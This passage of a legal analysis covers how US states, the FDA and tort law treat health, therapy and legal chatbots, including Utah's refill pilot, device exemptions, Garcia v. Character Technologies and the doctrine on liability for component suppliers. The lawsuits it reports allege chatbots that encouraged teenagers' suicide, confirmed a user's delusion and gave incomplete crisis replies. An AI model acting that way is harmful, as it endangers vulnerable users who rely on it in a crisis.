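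State attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties by suing under consumer law. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company preys on children and leads them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes that suit as a consumer-law action, in contrast to Pennsylvania's licensing claim. The best-known private suit against the company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, relies on product liability.

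### Utah's authorised exception

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot with Doctronic shows that a state can permit what its medical practice act would otherwise prohibit. The medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension, arguing that nobody had consulted it before the launch and that only licensed practitioners should oversee refills.

State officials replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to Manatt Health. They also promised to consult the board about future healthcare agreements. Their reply was a fair answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it did not address the board's objection to the later, largely unreviewed phase.

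The state's waiver, like the permissions for legal services in Utah and Arizona, should not excuse carelessness. A patient harmed by a renewal could still try to sue Doctronic for negligence, and the state's rules on human review would help her show what reasonable care required. Doctronic would cite the same rules in its defence if it had followed them exactly.

Utah has been more lenient with therapy chatbots as well. Its 2025 statute lets them talk to users if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have gone further by creating a licence for AI systems themselves, with a two-year provisional period, safety tests and a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice. Both legislatures had adjourned by the summer, and Manatt did not expect either bill to advance this year. The idea still deserves attention because a regulator could revoke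 an AI system's licence, but Delaware's new law rules out licensing AI systems.

### Whether the bans protect patients

The clearest argument for the therapy bans is the way some chatbots are marketed. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher who has studied AI in therapy, told the Daily Herald that nobody should be able to open the ChatGPT store and find a "licensed" therapy bot. Patients cannot judge such a claim, and app companies have no legitimate reason to make it.

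A company may be able to keep offering the same product by changing how it describes it. Earkick began to call its chatbot a therapist after users did so in reviews, because the word helped people find the app in searches. It later dropped therapy and medical terms but did not limit access in Illinois, where its co-founder found the law "very muddy", according to Newsday. The new description is more honest, but the law's advertising rule does not require the company to make the chatbot's answers safer.

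Other users may lose access to a specialised app and turn to a general chatbot that makes no therapeutic claims and so mostly falls outside these laws. This is a serious worry because ChatGPT's crisis responses were often incomplete in the late-life depression test, although specialised apps are not necessarily better. Nobody seems to have measured how many people switch or what happens to them.

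Such a study would have to measure how many users switch to another chatbot and how safe that chatbot is. As a hypothetical example, suppose a banned app gives dangerous replies to 20 of every 1,000 users in crisis, and a general chatbot gives them to 40. If half the app's users switch to the chatbot and the rest stop using AI, the total stays at 20. If three-quarters switch, it rises to 30. If the chatbot is as safe as the app, the ban reduces dangerous replies unless everyone switches. These totals don't count people who stop using AI and find no human help.

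Researchers could estimate the real figures by comparing Illinois with neighbouring states before and after August 2025. They would need usage data from the companies, since a survey would probably miss many people in crisis. Vermont's exemption for approved research is valuable because it lets clinicians test a therapy chatbot on patients under supervision and publish the results.

Laws on crisis responses look like a better remedy for users switching from therapy apps to general or companion chatbots. Manatt counts six states, including Colorado and Rhode Island, that passed laws this year requiring chatbot operators to detect signs of self-harm or suicidal thinking and respond appropriately, for example by referring the user to a crisis line. Most of these duties take effect in 2027. They depend on what a user says to the chatbot, and much less on whether the company calls it a therapist,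 so they can still protect someone who switches. Complying also takes more than changing a label, because the company has to build a detector and test whether it works.

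## Medical device regulation

The state therapy laws mostly regulate what a company claims about its service. Federal device law has a similar starting point, since it treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Two companies can therefore sell chatbots built on the same model, and only one may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Intended use and the manufacturer

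The federal definition of a device, quoted in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers any instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its cure, treatment or prevention. The FDA infers intended use from evidence such as advertising, labelling and the product's design. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression has made a device, whereas the developer of the underlying model has usually offered it for writing, coding and many other tasks. Carra, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center*, explain that a general language model is not automatically a device, but a version fine-tuned for a specific medical purpose might be.

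The definition of a device also includes "any component, part, or accessory", and the model inside a depression app is plainly a part of the app. But FDA quality regulations define a manufacturer as whoever designs, makes or assembles a finished device, and they exempt companies that only make components. The app company is the manufacturer, so it must seek the FDA's permission, run a quality system and report injuries. The model developer has these duties only if it sells a medical product itself.

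A company can get permission to sell a medical device in three main ways. 510(k) clearance, the usual route for moderate-risk devices, requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. De Novo review is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

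### Software for clinicians

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a device. One exemption covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps professionals decide on care. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's current guidance, lists four criteria, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
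2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A program that lists suitable cholesterol drugs from a patient's records can meet all four criteria. A program that reads the patient's scan fails the first. A sepsis alarm fails the third and fourth, partly because a doctor in an emergency has too little time to check the reasoning.

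The fourth criterion is the hardest for foundation models to meet. The FDA recommends that companies describe how they developed and validated the algorithm and what data they relied on. In one of its examples, software ranks depression treatments for a doctor by searching a database of studies. The FDA treats that software as a device because the doctor cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. An app company can link each recommendation to a guideline, but it cannot describe a model's training data if it has never seen that data.

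The agency accepts other ways of meeting the criterion, so a tool that retrieves and displays its sources may well qualify. It is less certain whether doctors would then independently review the basis for its recommendations. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and corrected the new version later that month. Critics had complained that the old guidance imposed conditions not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion. But the FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements if only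 one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may offer a doctor one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA does not review such a product before sale, so the company is the first to judge which alternatives are improbable. It could be wrong in the cases where a doctor most needs to see them.

### The wellness exemption

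Congress also exempted software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to disease. The FDA goes further and does not enforce device rules against low-risk wellness products, including some whose makers mention a disease. Much depends on how a company words its claims. It may say that its app helps people manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. It may also say that an app that records sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle.

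The FDA decides whether a product is low-risk by asking whether it is invasive, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples of risky products include sunlamps, lasers and brain stimulators. A chatbot that mishandles suicidal users arguably also needs specific controls, but the FDA gives no example of harm from conversation.

The agency revised this guidance on the same day in January, mainly to allow more wearables, such as wristbands that estimate blood pressure. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual for the FDA to make such changes to both documents without first seeking public comment. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the revision does not specifically address AI, which leaves generative AI's status unclear.

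In its discussion of wearables, the FDA excludes from the exemption products whose advertising, interface or "functionality" includes treatment guidance. If the agency applied that exclusion to chatbots, a stress app that told a user to change her antidepressant dose would lose the exemption, however carefully the company worded its advertising.

### Four products

| Product | Likely status | What could change it |
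|---|---|---|
| Symptom checker for patients | Device, because it advises patients; the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low | More specific or urgent advice makes enforcement more likely |
| Tool for doctors | Exempt if it meets all four criteria | Reading a scan or sounding an urgent alarm makes it a device |
| Therapy app | Device if the company offers it to treat depression | Offering it only for stress or relaxation may make it a wellness product |
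| General chatbot | Usually not a device | Promoting it for diagnosis or treatment could make it one |

The FDA's policy on medical apps has long included symptom checklists among the functions the agency does not plan to regulate, if they only suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. Older symptom checkers fit that description fairly well. A chatbot that questions a patient and tells him to stay at home goes further, so its maker cannot safely assume that the policy covers it.

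ChatGPT Health is harder to classify. OpenAI presents it as a way for people to understand their own health information, but in tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues it also recommended where and how soon to seek care. The FDA says that software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, so there is a reasonable argument that ChatGPT Health does. Meeting the definition has little practical effect, however, if the regulator does not act. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) write in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that developers keep releasing unapproved public apps that meet the device criteria of both the United States and the European Union.

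### The November 2025 advisory meeting

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. The chair excluded general-purpose chatbots from the discussion. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

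The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical prescription app, built on a language model, for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The patient in the scenario had repeatedly refused to see a therapist. Members thought such an app could reach people who would otherwise get no help, but worried that it would miss signs of self-harm, invent advice or change its behaviour over time. They wanted trials that began under clinicians' supervision, counted missed emergencies and compared the app with something better than a waiting list. Several also wanted the label to include information about the foundation model.

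The FDA then asked about versions that patients could buy without a prescription. For people who already had a diagnosis, members would consider these versions only for mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use. They saw much greater risk in an app that diagnosed and treated depression by itself, because it would also have to rule out other illnesses and identify suicidal users. An app that did this for several conditions worried them most. For patients aged 21 or younger, they wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, and an app developed for each age group.

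Committee member Dr Clarkson asked who would be accountable once such a device was on sale. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, answered that developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. He presumably meant whoever builds the therapy tool, which may not be the company that trained the model. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said that deployers are usually liable in practice because technology companies have nothing like the malpractice system. He suggested that companies estimate the risks as insurers do and agree on indemnities (promises to repay another party's losses).

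Therabot improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial, according to Jacobson. But his staff reviewed every message and intervened when necessary, so the trial is much better evidence for supervised use than for an app that people use alone.

### What has followed

According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app maker, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition by 29 September 2026, when its list of AI devices had 1,614 entries. In July, the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription digital treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI.

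In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which asks 26 questions and proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The discussion paper suggests rating risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A therapy app that talks to suicidal users without supervision would rate high on both scales. But the FDA would apply them only to devices, so an app that qualified as a wellness product would not be rated.

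The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Michael Abrams of Public Citizen had opposed this approach at the advisory meeting, saying the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reported in September that the government was already letting medical AI reach patients before its makers had proved it safe.

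The paper had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. The FDA has not yet turned the paper into guidance.

### Models that device makers cannot inspect

A device maker is responsible for its whole product, including a model that another company can change. Carra and colleagues point out that device rules cover the entire development process, but the developer of a general model probably did not follow them and may not share its records. The maker therefore has to rely heavily on validation, or testing whether the finished device works for its intended users. A therapy-app company would test the model, system prompt and crisis filter together, preferably in long conversations with real people.

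The maker must also control its suppliers. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. The standard requires a company to choose suppliers according to the risk, check what they deliver and, where applicable, get their written agreement to give notice before important changes. A large model developer may refuse to negotiate with a small app company. The app company can then use a fixed version of the model, run an open-weight model on its own machines or buy from someone else. If the developer eventually withdraws the fixed version, the company will face the same problem again.

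A device maker can make planned updates without a new application if the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects, how it will test them and what risks they carry. For example, a plan might let the maker adopt a new model version only if it misses no more than 10 of 1,000 simulated crises. The maker must be able to run this test before the new version reaches patients, which it can't do if the model's developer replaces the model without notice.

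When a manufacturer learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it generally has 30 days to report this to the FDA. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. A developer that only supplies the model has no such duty. If the same fault in a model injures one user in each of ten apps, the app companies may each report an isolated incident without the developer, the only party that can correct the model, hearing about any of them. App companies and developers can fix this by agreeing to share incident reports.

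The FDA's discussion paper proposes voluntary files on foundation models. A developer could confidentially describe to the agency its training methods, safety measures, health tests and the model's known limitations, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications, according to HLTH (2026). In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a maker of gel capsules that shows its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company that buys the capsules.

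The comparison also shows the proposal's limits. The app company still could not read the file, and the FDA would not be approving the model. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Developers might take part to win customers among device makers, but some may hesitate to record known weaknesses that an injured patient's lawyer could later demand to see.

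### How FDA permission affects lawsuits

Federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. A jury verdict can count as such a requirement, because it holds the manufacturer liable for not designing the device or writing its warnings differently. How much protection a manufacturer gets depends mainly on how the FDA let its device onto the market.

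In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, allegedly because of a defective wire. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker under 510(k) as equivalent to an older one. The Supreme Court let her sue for negligence and strict liability because the FDA had compared the device with its predecessor and had not required a particular design. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took about 20 hours on average and a premarket approval review about 1,200.

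In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had granted the device full premarket approval, and the Supreme Court held that federal law barred claims that the company should have made or labelled it differently. A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to change an approved design in ways that affect safety. A patient can still sue under a state rule that matches a federal requirement, for instance if the company departed from the approved design.

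If the company in the therapy-app case had full premarket approval, the user would probably lose a claim that the company should have chosen a safer model, but could sue if the company had switched off the FDA-approved crisis filter. With 510(k) clearance, both claims would normally remain open. The law is less settled for De Novo review. A company could argue that the FDA had set requirements for its particular type of device, an argument that succeeded for tampon warnings in *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997).

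At the 2025 meeting, Abrams warned that companies might use FDA authorisation to shield themselves from liability. His concern is well founded for full premarket approval but weaker for 510(k) clearance, the route most AI devices have taken to market. Ong and colleagues describe a problem with that route that critics call predicate creep. Each new device can differ slightly from the last, until the newest has little in common with the one regulators originally examined closely. The FDA could clear a language model as equivalent to much simpler software. Under *Lohr*, the model's users could at least sue over a danger the FDA had missed in the comparison.

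Approval does not protect a clinician who uses the device carelessly. A wellness app has no approval, so *Riegel* would not protect its maker.

### Wellness labels and general models

A company that sells a chatbot for stress rather than depression can avoid clinical trials, FDA review and mandatory injury reports. This choice of wording can also help it avoid state therapy bans, as Earkick's change of description shows. Users may not notice any difference. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the committee that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable person can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis.

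The wellness label has commercial drawbacks too. The company cannot advertise its product as a treatment for depression, and the payment expert who addressed the committee said that health insurers tend to favour FDA-cleared prescription products. For a company that sells subscriptions directly to the public, these drawbacks are probably small compared with the cost of a large trial.

Slingshot AI, whose app Ash supports users with stress and relationship problems, defended the wellness category at the meeting. Its psychologist, Thomas Hull, argued that people turn to generative AI because they cannot get other help, and that well-designed products carry little risk under the existing rules. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them. Such notices are accurate and easy to add, but they do not show that the app recognises a crisis.

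Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals are urging the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for generative AI devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This would not cover the developer of a general model that does not count as a device. To cover that developer, the FDA would have to treat widespread medical use as evidence of intended use, or Congress would have to change the definition of a device.

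The best reason to regulate general models is that many people use them for health advice, whatever the developer intended. A developer can also fix a fault in its model for every app at once, while hundreds of app companies would each have to find the fault and work around it.

But nobody can test a general model on every medical question, and the developer would need to repeat much of the testing for each new version. If the FDA required approval before release, developers might make their models refuse health questions, and people who cannot see a doctor would lose a useful source of information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay access and discourage investment, and asks the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the statutory definition of a medical device.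 The Chamber's position is unsurprising because it represents foundation-model companies, but testing is a real problem.

A narrower rule could cover products that a developer offers specifically for health, such as ChatGPT Health, without covering the model behind them. The FDA could require developers to test emergency advice and crisis responses, report serious injuries, and retest after each major update. People would still ask the ordinary chatbot about their symptoms, and a developer might avoid the rule by dropping the health label while keeping the features. The FDA could prevent such relabeling by considering what the product does as well as what the company calls it, as it already does for wearables.

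## Product liability for the app and for the model inside it

A user injured by a chatbot may sue its maker under product liability law, whether or not the maker needed the FDA's permission to sell it. This law covers any business that sells or distributes a defective product, from the manufacturer to the shop, and under some tests the user does not have to prove that anyone was careless. But she must persuade the court that the chatbot is a product and that her complaint is about more than its words.

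### Whether advice is a product

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claims against the publisher. It held that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and it worried that strict liability for mistaken ideas would deter people from publishing. It also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

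Ten years earlier the same court had treated aeronautical charts as products. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from an airliner crash on the approach to Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. Jeppesen's chart showed the approach from above and from the side, and the two views appeared to share a scale when their scales were very different. Every figure on the chart was correct, but pilots relied on the picture at a glance. In *Winter* the court explained that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product.

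Chatbots work both like aeronautical charts and like encyclopedias. When an app turns a patient's answers into an instruction to see a doctor within 48 hours, she uses the instruction like a chart, acting on it without studying the reasoning. She uses the same app like an encyclopedia when she asks what asthma is. Both plaintiffs and defendants can therefore cite *Winter* in support of their positions.

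Software companies have mostly escaped these suits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* gives several reasons. Plaintiffs struggle to show that something intangible caused a physical injury, and programmers have no agreed standard of care. Companies also disclaim liability in their terms of service. Courts stopped accepting such disclaimers for physical goods decades ago but still largely accept them for software. Software companies' protection has begun to weaken, however. In 2025, for example, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product.

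### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), by Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The case concerns Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also to one that posed as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. His parents took him to a human therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after one of the characters asked him to "come home" to her.

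His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they would support a claim.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Judge Conway held that it was a product for claims based on defects in the app, but not for claims based on ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about both the app's design (the lack of an age check, the missing tools for reporting problems and the characters' human mannerisms) and its content (the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide). Conway let the product claims proceed because Garcia alleged that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

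This reasoning helps the family of a teenager who became attached to a chatbot more than it helps a patient who was told the wrong dose. A wrong dose is content, like the encyclopedia's mistake about mushrooms. The patient's lawyer would have to trace it to a feature of the app, such as a missing dose check or a system prompt that discourages follow-up questions. A good lawyer can probably describe most bad advice as the result of such a feature, so the distinction between content and features may not keep many cases out of court.

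Conway also let Garcia's negligence claim proceed, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Garcia's consumer-protection claim survived because Sewell had allegedly believed that the characters were real people. The therapist character mattered less, since Garcia never specifically alleged that he thought it held a real licence.

The ruling on Google matters more for model developers. Character.AI's founders built a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public, and they left in 2021 to start their own company. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product and the integration created the defect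 that caused the harm.

Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier if the founders had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and supplied computing power the app could not have existed without, and Conway found this enough for the claim to proceed. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, citing alleged internal reports about LaMDA's dangers and cloud services that Google had tailored to the company's needs. A Google spokesperson replied that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

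In July 2025 the court refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, the National Law Review notes. Character.AI and Google then agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, according to a January 2026 news report that Ramakrishnan cites. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied a part of it, so *Garcia* remains a well-reasoned trial-court opinion that does not bind other judges.

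### Chatbot cases since Garcia

The next rulings will probably come from California. In February 2026 a state judge ordered coordination of a group of suits against OpenAI, listed in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One of them, *Raine*, concerns a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. In another, *First County Bank*, the plaintiff alleges that a man killed his mother after ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him.

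The later chatbot rulings so far seem to have been about procedure. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. He decided only that the suit overlapped too little with the state cases to justify waiting for them, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

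In May, Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The case appears to be the one described in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, probably the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini. Google's argument has some force against an objection to one particular sentence, but much less if the father can show that the chatbot regularly responds dangerously to the same kind of message, because an engineer can test and change that behaviour.

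California judges disagree about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a state judge held that they are not but let negligence claims proceed, while a federal judge in parallel litigation treated some of their features as products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the question as still open and reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features. Plaintiffs can therefore win without showing that a platform is a product, though they must prove that the company was careless. Legislators could also settle the question. The European Union has done so by counting software as a product, and a U.S. federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would do so for AI systems.

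### Design defects

If one bottle in a batch has a cracked neck, that bottle has a manufacturing defect. Everyone who uses a given version of a model gets the same weights, so a dangerous answer is more likely to reflect a design defect, which affects the whole product line.

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability, the injured person must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts weigh the cost of the alternative against the harm it would prevent. Hyperdimensional observes that this test is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

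Suppose a therapy app's filter reads only the latest message, and the crises it misses lead to two injuries a year costing $2 million each. A filter that reads the whole chat would be a reasonable alternative, because it would prevent one of those injuries for $600,000 a year, including the time clinicians would spend on extra false alarms. A filter that ended every conversation about sadness might prevent both injuries, but it would make the app useless to the people it is meant for.

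California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. A product is also defective there if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the Raine family rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology. Under the state's other test, once the plaintiff shows that the product's design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury instruction Ramakrishnan quotes lists the cost and feasibility of a safer design among the factors to consider.

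A plaintiff can often find an alternative design for an app. A lawyer could point, for example, to the short system prompt that Hua and colleagues tested, an easy change that reduced premature self-care advice.

A safer alternative design is harder to identify for the model itself. Ramakrishnan points out that training sets a model's weights by trial and error, so nobody designed the tendency that did the harm. The developer's mistake may have been to test too little before release. A jury that must compare "designs" will struggle with that complaint, whereas under negligence it can ask whether the testing was adequate. A plaintiff might point to a rival's safer model, but the developer could reply that it is a different product with its own strengths and weaknesses.

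In his essay for Stanford Law School, Kahana treats the refusals he wants from legal chatbots as part of a reasonable alternative design. The model would also state which courts' rules it had not accounted for, and outside experts would vet it before release. He argues that developers could have adopted this design years ago. A court would have to count the loss of help to users like the tenant as a disadvantage of the design.

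### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because the seller did not warn about a danger. The plaintiff must show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. In Florida, she loses if she didn't read the product's warnings or already knew of the risk. Judge Conway found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and did not require her to show a history of obeying warnings. Many courts go further and presume that people would have heeded an adequate warning.

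A warning shown when an app is installed is a poor safeguard against bad advice, because a user in crisis is unlikely to remember it. A specific warning at the right moment can help, such as a notice that the app's dosing advice has never been tested, shown when a user asks about her pills. But Kahana stresses that a manufacturer cannot use a disclaimer to avoid liability for a design defect that makes a product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use.

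### Why most bad legal advice falls outside

Product liability compensates for injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff who has lost only money generally cannot recover under it. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ships' turbines malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court rejected the product liability claim and held that the buyers had to rely on their contracts, in which they could have bargained for a better warranty.

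Most bad legal advice causes only financial loss. If the tenant withholds $400 on an app's advice, loses her flat and spends $6,000 on moving and higher rent, the economic loss rule bars a product claim, however defective the app. Kahana calls the insurer's suit against OpenAI a product liability case, but the insurer is claiming its legal bills, so the same rule would probably defeat the theory he recommends.

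Bad legal advice can also lead to physical injury, as when a woman follows an app's wrong instructions for getting a protective order and her former partner then attacks and injures her. She would still have to prove that a valid order would have prevented the attack. Harmful medical advice usually causes bodily injury, and the patient can then also claim lost earnings and other resulting financial losses. In therapy cases, a suicide or an overdose counts as bodily injury, but a user whose app worsens her depression without bodily harm may be unable to recover damages.

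Under the rule, a lawyer who misses a deadline may have to pay for the lost claim, but an app company that gives a customer the wrong deadline may owe her nothing in tort unless a court finds a professional relationship similar to that between lawyer and client.

Ramakrishnan would narrow this gap by requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release models that do things that would be fraud or another serious wrong if a person did them. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue a bank for negligently supervising the employee who had deceived it. His proposal would not cover a mistaken deadline, which would not be fraud if a person gave it by mistake. He also suggests a broader duty based on people's clear safety expectations. That duty might cover an invented citation, but courts would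 have to depart further from existing law to adopt it.

### The developer as an upstream supplier

An injured user can usually sue the app company as the seller of the product. Holding the developer of the model inside the app liable is harder, because courts have long limited the liability of firms that supply a part or material for someone else's product.

Under the component rule from *Garcia*, the first question is whether the model itself was defective. A sound part does not become defective because a buyer uses it dangerously. A useful test is whether the model's behaviour would be dangerous in most apps. Encouraging suicidal users to kill themselves is dangerous in a homework app as well as in a therapy app. A warm and overly agreeable model may be harmless in other apps. If an app company presents it as a therapist, the defect lies mainly in the app.

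The user can instead try to show that the developer substantially participated in the integration, which takes more than ordinary cooperation. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), which Conway cited, a company that had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn had not participated substantially. A developer that sells standard API access seems even less involved than that company, but one that sends engineers to tune a therapy app's crisis responses seems much more involved.

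Conway gave weight to the computing power that Google supplied. Any developer that sells a model through an API also supplies computing power, on servers it owns or rents, and the app stops working without them. If other courts reasoned the same way, every API developer might count as a participant. They will more likely confine the ruling to its facts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how Character.AI grew out of Google, left and partly returned, a history that few app companies share with their supplier. Fear of suits against suppliers led Congress to protect makers of implant materials in 1998, but AI developers have no such immunity.

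The California Supreme Court set out the sophisticated intermediary rule in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). A supplier need not warn the final users if it adequately warns its buyer, or if it knows that the buyer is aware or should be aware of the specific danger. In either case, the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. Special Electric had sold a pipe manufacturer some of the asbestos in its pipes, and a warehouse worker who handled them developed cancer. The company lost because it had not shown such reliance on the manufacturer.

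A developer could invoke this rule if it told an app company that the model's safety training weakens in long chats. Its defense would be stronger if it also required the company to pass the warning on to users and checked that it did. OpenAI no longer asks app companies to register their applications, so it may find it hard to prove that it relied on a company it had never examined. Courts also consider how easily the supplier could have warned users itself. A developer can train its model to include warnings about its limits in its replies, whereas an asbestos seller could not print a label on every pipe.

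Under the learned intermediary rule, a warning to the doctor can be enough. The rule suits a diagnostic tool that a physician consults, provided the developer gives her useful warnings, such as the model's error rate for each group of patients. No doctor prescribes ChatGPT Health, so the rule does not suit it. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the rule fully to a contraceptive maker that had advertised directly to patients, as most therapy apps do. A clinician who sees only flagged chats is a poor substitute for a prescribing doctor, because she never decides whether the app is right for the user.

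A developer may also have a defence if someone else later modified the model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable because someone else had substantially altered a safe machine and made it dangerous. An app company that removes a model's safety training through fine-tuning has done much the same thing. Writing a system prompt is different, because the developer sells the model to be customised that way.

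The defence applies only if the modification caused the harm, so fine-tuning a model to write in a friendlier tone should not excuse a dangerous answer that the original would have given anyway. In many states, a manufacturer also remains liable if it could have foreseen the change. Even in New York, *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) held that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard. A developer that sells fine-tuning would find it difficult to argue that it could not foresee customers modifying its model.

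The most ambitious theory would make a developer liable for a model that someone else supplied. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), a pregnant woman took a generic drug to delay labour, and her twins later sued over alleged brain damage. Novartis had not made the pills and had sold its rights to the brand-name version years before, but the California Supreme Court let the twins sue it over the drug's label. Federal law required generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label, so only the brand-name maker could have improved the warning.

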